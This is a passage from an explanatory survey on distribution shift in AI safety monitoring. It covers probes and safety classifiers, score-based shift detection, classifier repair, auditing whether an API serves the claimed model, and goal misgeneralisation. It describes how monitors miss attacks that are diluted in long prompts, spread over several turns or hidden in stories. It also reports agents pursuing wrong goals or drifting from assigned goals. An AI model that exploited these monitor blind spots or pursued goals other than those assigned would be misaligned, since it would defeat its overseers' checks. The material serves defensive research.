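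The usual definition of shift works better for the small models that monitor a large one. A safety classifier labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A probe does the same with less computation by using the large model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing a prompt. Both typically learn from a narrow set of labelled examples, so their developers know what the source data contain.

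### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because including prompts of up to a million tokens meant training needed 22 times the resources. The test data included attacks hidden among long stretches of computer code, conversations that gradually turned malicious, and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story.

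The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so the other tokens in a long prompt can outweigh an attack. Suppose tokens in an attack score +4, all others score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. The probe catches a 500-token attack in a 1,000-token prompt, where the average is 1.5, but misses the same attack in a 900,000-token prompt, where the average is about −0.997.

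Using the highest token score instead avoids dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

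| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe, learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
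| Probe, highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The new design solved most of the length problem without any long training prompts, but it did not solve the other problems. The selected probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks even though its training data included such conversations, and no method was best on every kind of shift.

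Kramár and colleagues also used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

A probe can also fail when the model it monitors changes, because a new model represents the same prompt with different numbers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by its angular distances to several hundred fixed examples, which gives all models a shared coordinate system. A probe for unsafe answers had an AUROC of 0.95 on the model it was trained on and 0.86 on other models, without using any labels from them. On a second dataset,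 the figures were 0.88 and 0.84. Transfer sometimes failed even when a newly trained probe could easily detect the same property, so the old probe still needs to be tested on the new model.

### A safety classifier in a public competition

One task in the PAN 2026 competition was to judge whether an AI model's written reasoning in response to a query was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for this task. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, was 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the test data, which is lower than the score of about 0.5 that flipping a coin would get if the two labels were equally common.

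The test data differed from the training data in several ways at once. The training examples had 40 to 56 reasoning steps on average and were in a single language, while the test examples averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the loss.

In Condrey's table, two methods have lower test scores than the model with the best validation score, although Condrey writes that this model had the worst test score. Among the four methods with both scores, those that did better on validation tended to do better on the test. Validation was therefore somewhat useful for ranking the methods, but it greatly overstated their performance.

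Condrey got better results by splitting the task into two simpler parts, asking a large language model whether the query was harmful and searching the reasoning for refusals using patterns in 22 languages. This method scored 0.640. Adding more language-model judgements raised the score to 0.660, which placed third among seven teams. The winning team scored 0.75.

### Monitoring a safety classifier's scores

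An operator without labels can still monitor a safety classifier's scores for shift. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this for four classifiers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

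The table gives the average number of shifted prompts that arrived before the alarm. The last column gives the share of harmless 500-prompt streams that set off an alarm. The table omits a fifth kind of shift because the software had cut off most of the harmful text.

| Classifier | Rephrased harmful prompts | Harmful prompts in Singlish | Real jailbreaks | Harmful prompts with optimised suffixes | False alarms |
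|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, but Leong counts 86.8% as valid detections. The rest are excluded because the alarm came before the shift or a matching harmless stream also set one off. At the false alarm rates of 2% to 9.5% per 500 prompts, a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day would have roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day, which would be a burden in practice.

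Leong calibrated DeBERTa's threshold on one source of harmless prompts. Adding code, creative writing and other conversations to the traffic raised its false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong also applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the classifiers' internal features. MMD detected the shift in all 120 shifted streams at the first check and raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of harmless windows. Leong tested detection only on windows made up entirely of shifted prompts, so the results don't show that MMD is faster than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

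These shifts are easy to detect because nearly all the prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful. Even a perfect classifier would score the two groups very differently, so an alarm is not evidence that the classifier has become less accurate. A classifier can also fail without triggering an alarm. Leong streamed 22 attacks that had evaded DeBERTa, most of which it scored as safe, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Twenty-two prompts are few for a window of 100 or 200, but more attacks of this kind would also resemble harmless traffic to a monitor that uses only the scores.

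### Repairing a classifier with a few hundred labels

After an alarm, the operator can label some recent cases and correct the classifier without retraining it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, add two probes that read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where an error means something harmful got through, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, where an error means something harmless was blocked. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

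Even before any shift, this made Llama Guard 3 follow the operator's written policy more closely. On one dataset, its agreement with a language model that applied the policy rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. The probes caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard had passed, but the share of harmless items blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%.

The same estimates can also detect shift. Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and then mixed them into ordinary traffic one at a time, raising their share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share reached 11.5%, after about 420 items from the new category had arrived. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores detected the shift slightly later, at 13.4%, but raised no false alarms.

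In a separate experiment, each alarm triggered an attempt to repair the probes. The operator labeled 300 recent cases, refitted the probes and checked them on another 300. The update passed if, compared with before the shift, the share of violations caught had fallen by at most 5 percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked had risen by at most 5 points. Otherwise the operator labeled more cases, up to 1,500 in total. The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, with a median of 600 labels.

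The new probes caught more violations than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 episodes. The median change over all the repairs was 1.4 points, and each measurement had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. Many of the alarms may therefore have been triggered by shifts that did little harm. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a few hundred labels can check a classifier than that they can repair it.

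### Which model is behind an API?

Many customers use an API to connect to a language model that runs on another company's computers. That provider may save money by quantising the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits, or may replace it with another model. Either change shifts the distribution of answers, even though the customer's prompts stay the same.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect such changes by comparing answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They use MMD with a string kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two texts. For two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

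k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The kernel counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt match, and it is zero for answers to different prompts. If two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, two from the API match at 24, and one from each match at 19, then MMD² is 20 + 24 − 2 × 19 = 6. Simulating the test on the trusted model gives the threshold.

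This kernel isn't characteristic, because it compares only how often each token occurs at each position. Like the separate tests of weight and dose described earlier, it misses changes in how tokens are combined. Kernels that compare whole answers can detect such changes, but they need more data because long answers rarely repeat exactly.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking. It had much less power against the mildest change, storing the parameters in 16 bits instead of 32. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 endpoints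 met this criterion, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A different distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming benchmark, MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy because both endpoints were usually wrong, in different ways.

A provider could also detect repeated prompts from a customer and answer them with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted local copy and scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under that copy. If the API's answer scores higher than 83 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.83. When the two models are the same,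 ranks over many prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the auditor checks with a Cramér–von Mises test.

The table gives each test's power, averaged over all possible shares of answers from the altered model.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Three models, 8-bit | 5–13% | 4–16% |
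| Hidden instruction to ignore safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests used 100 API answers, less than half the number used in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, so the lower MMD figures are consistent with the earlier ones. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantisation.

The string kernel is also sensitive to formatting. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. MMD detected a difference in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. The rank-based test detected a difference in 19% of trials without any correction.

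### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent, a system that chooses actions, can also fail in a new environment without losing its skills, by using them for the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

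During training, "go right" earned the same reward as "reach the coin", so the reward did not favour the intended goal. The coin's position is a spurious correlation, like colour in the digit problem. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns low reward but its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an arbitrary rule for choosing actions.

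A success rate alone can hide the problem because agents sometimes reach the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents achieve the suspected wrong goal, to check that they haven't lost their skills.

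Language models are harder to study this way because their training has no single reward or environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of data, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

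In experiments, language-model agents have also changed goals during a task. In *Technical Report* (2025), every agent tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure, and drifted more after working longer towards an intermediate goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) instructed agents to maximise profit for 15 steps, then to minimise emissions for ten more. Whether they switched varied greatly between model families. These agents had conflicting goals in the text before them, so that text may have caused the drift, rather than a wrong goal learned in training. The results show that competence at a task is weak evidence of which goal an agent will pursue later.

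A test that measures the distance between old and new inputs may not reveal any of this. Suppose one CoinRun agent has learned to reach the coin and another to go right. The opening screens of the new levels are the same for both agents, so a two-sample test on those screens gives the same p-value for both, although only the agent that goes right will fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour elsewhere. Situations in which the behaviour differs may also be rare. If one occurs in one task in 1,000, a sample of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of containing no example.

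Developers can instead create situations in which the likely goals lead to different actions. In the coin experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the level. Both remedies depend on someone suspecting that the agent might learn to move right rather than seek the coin.
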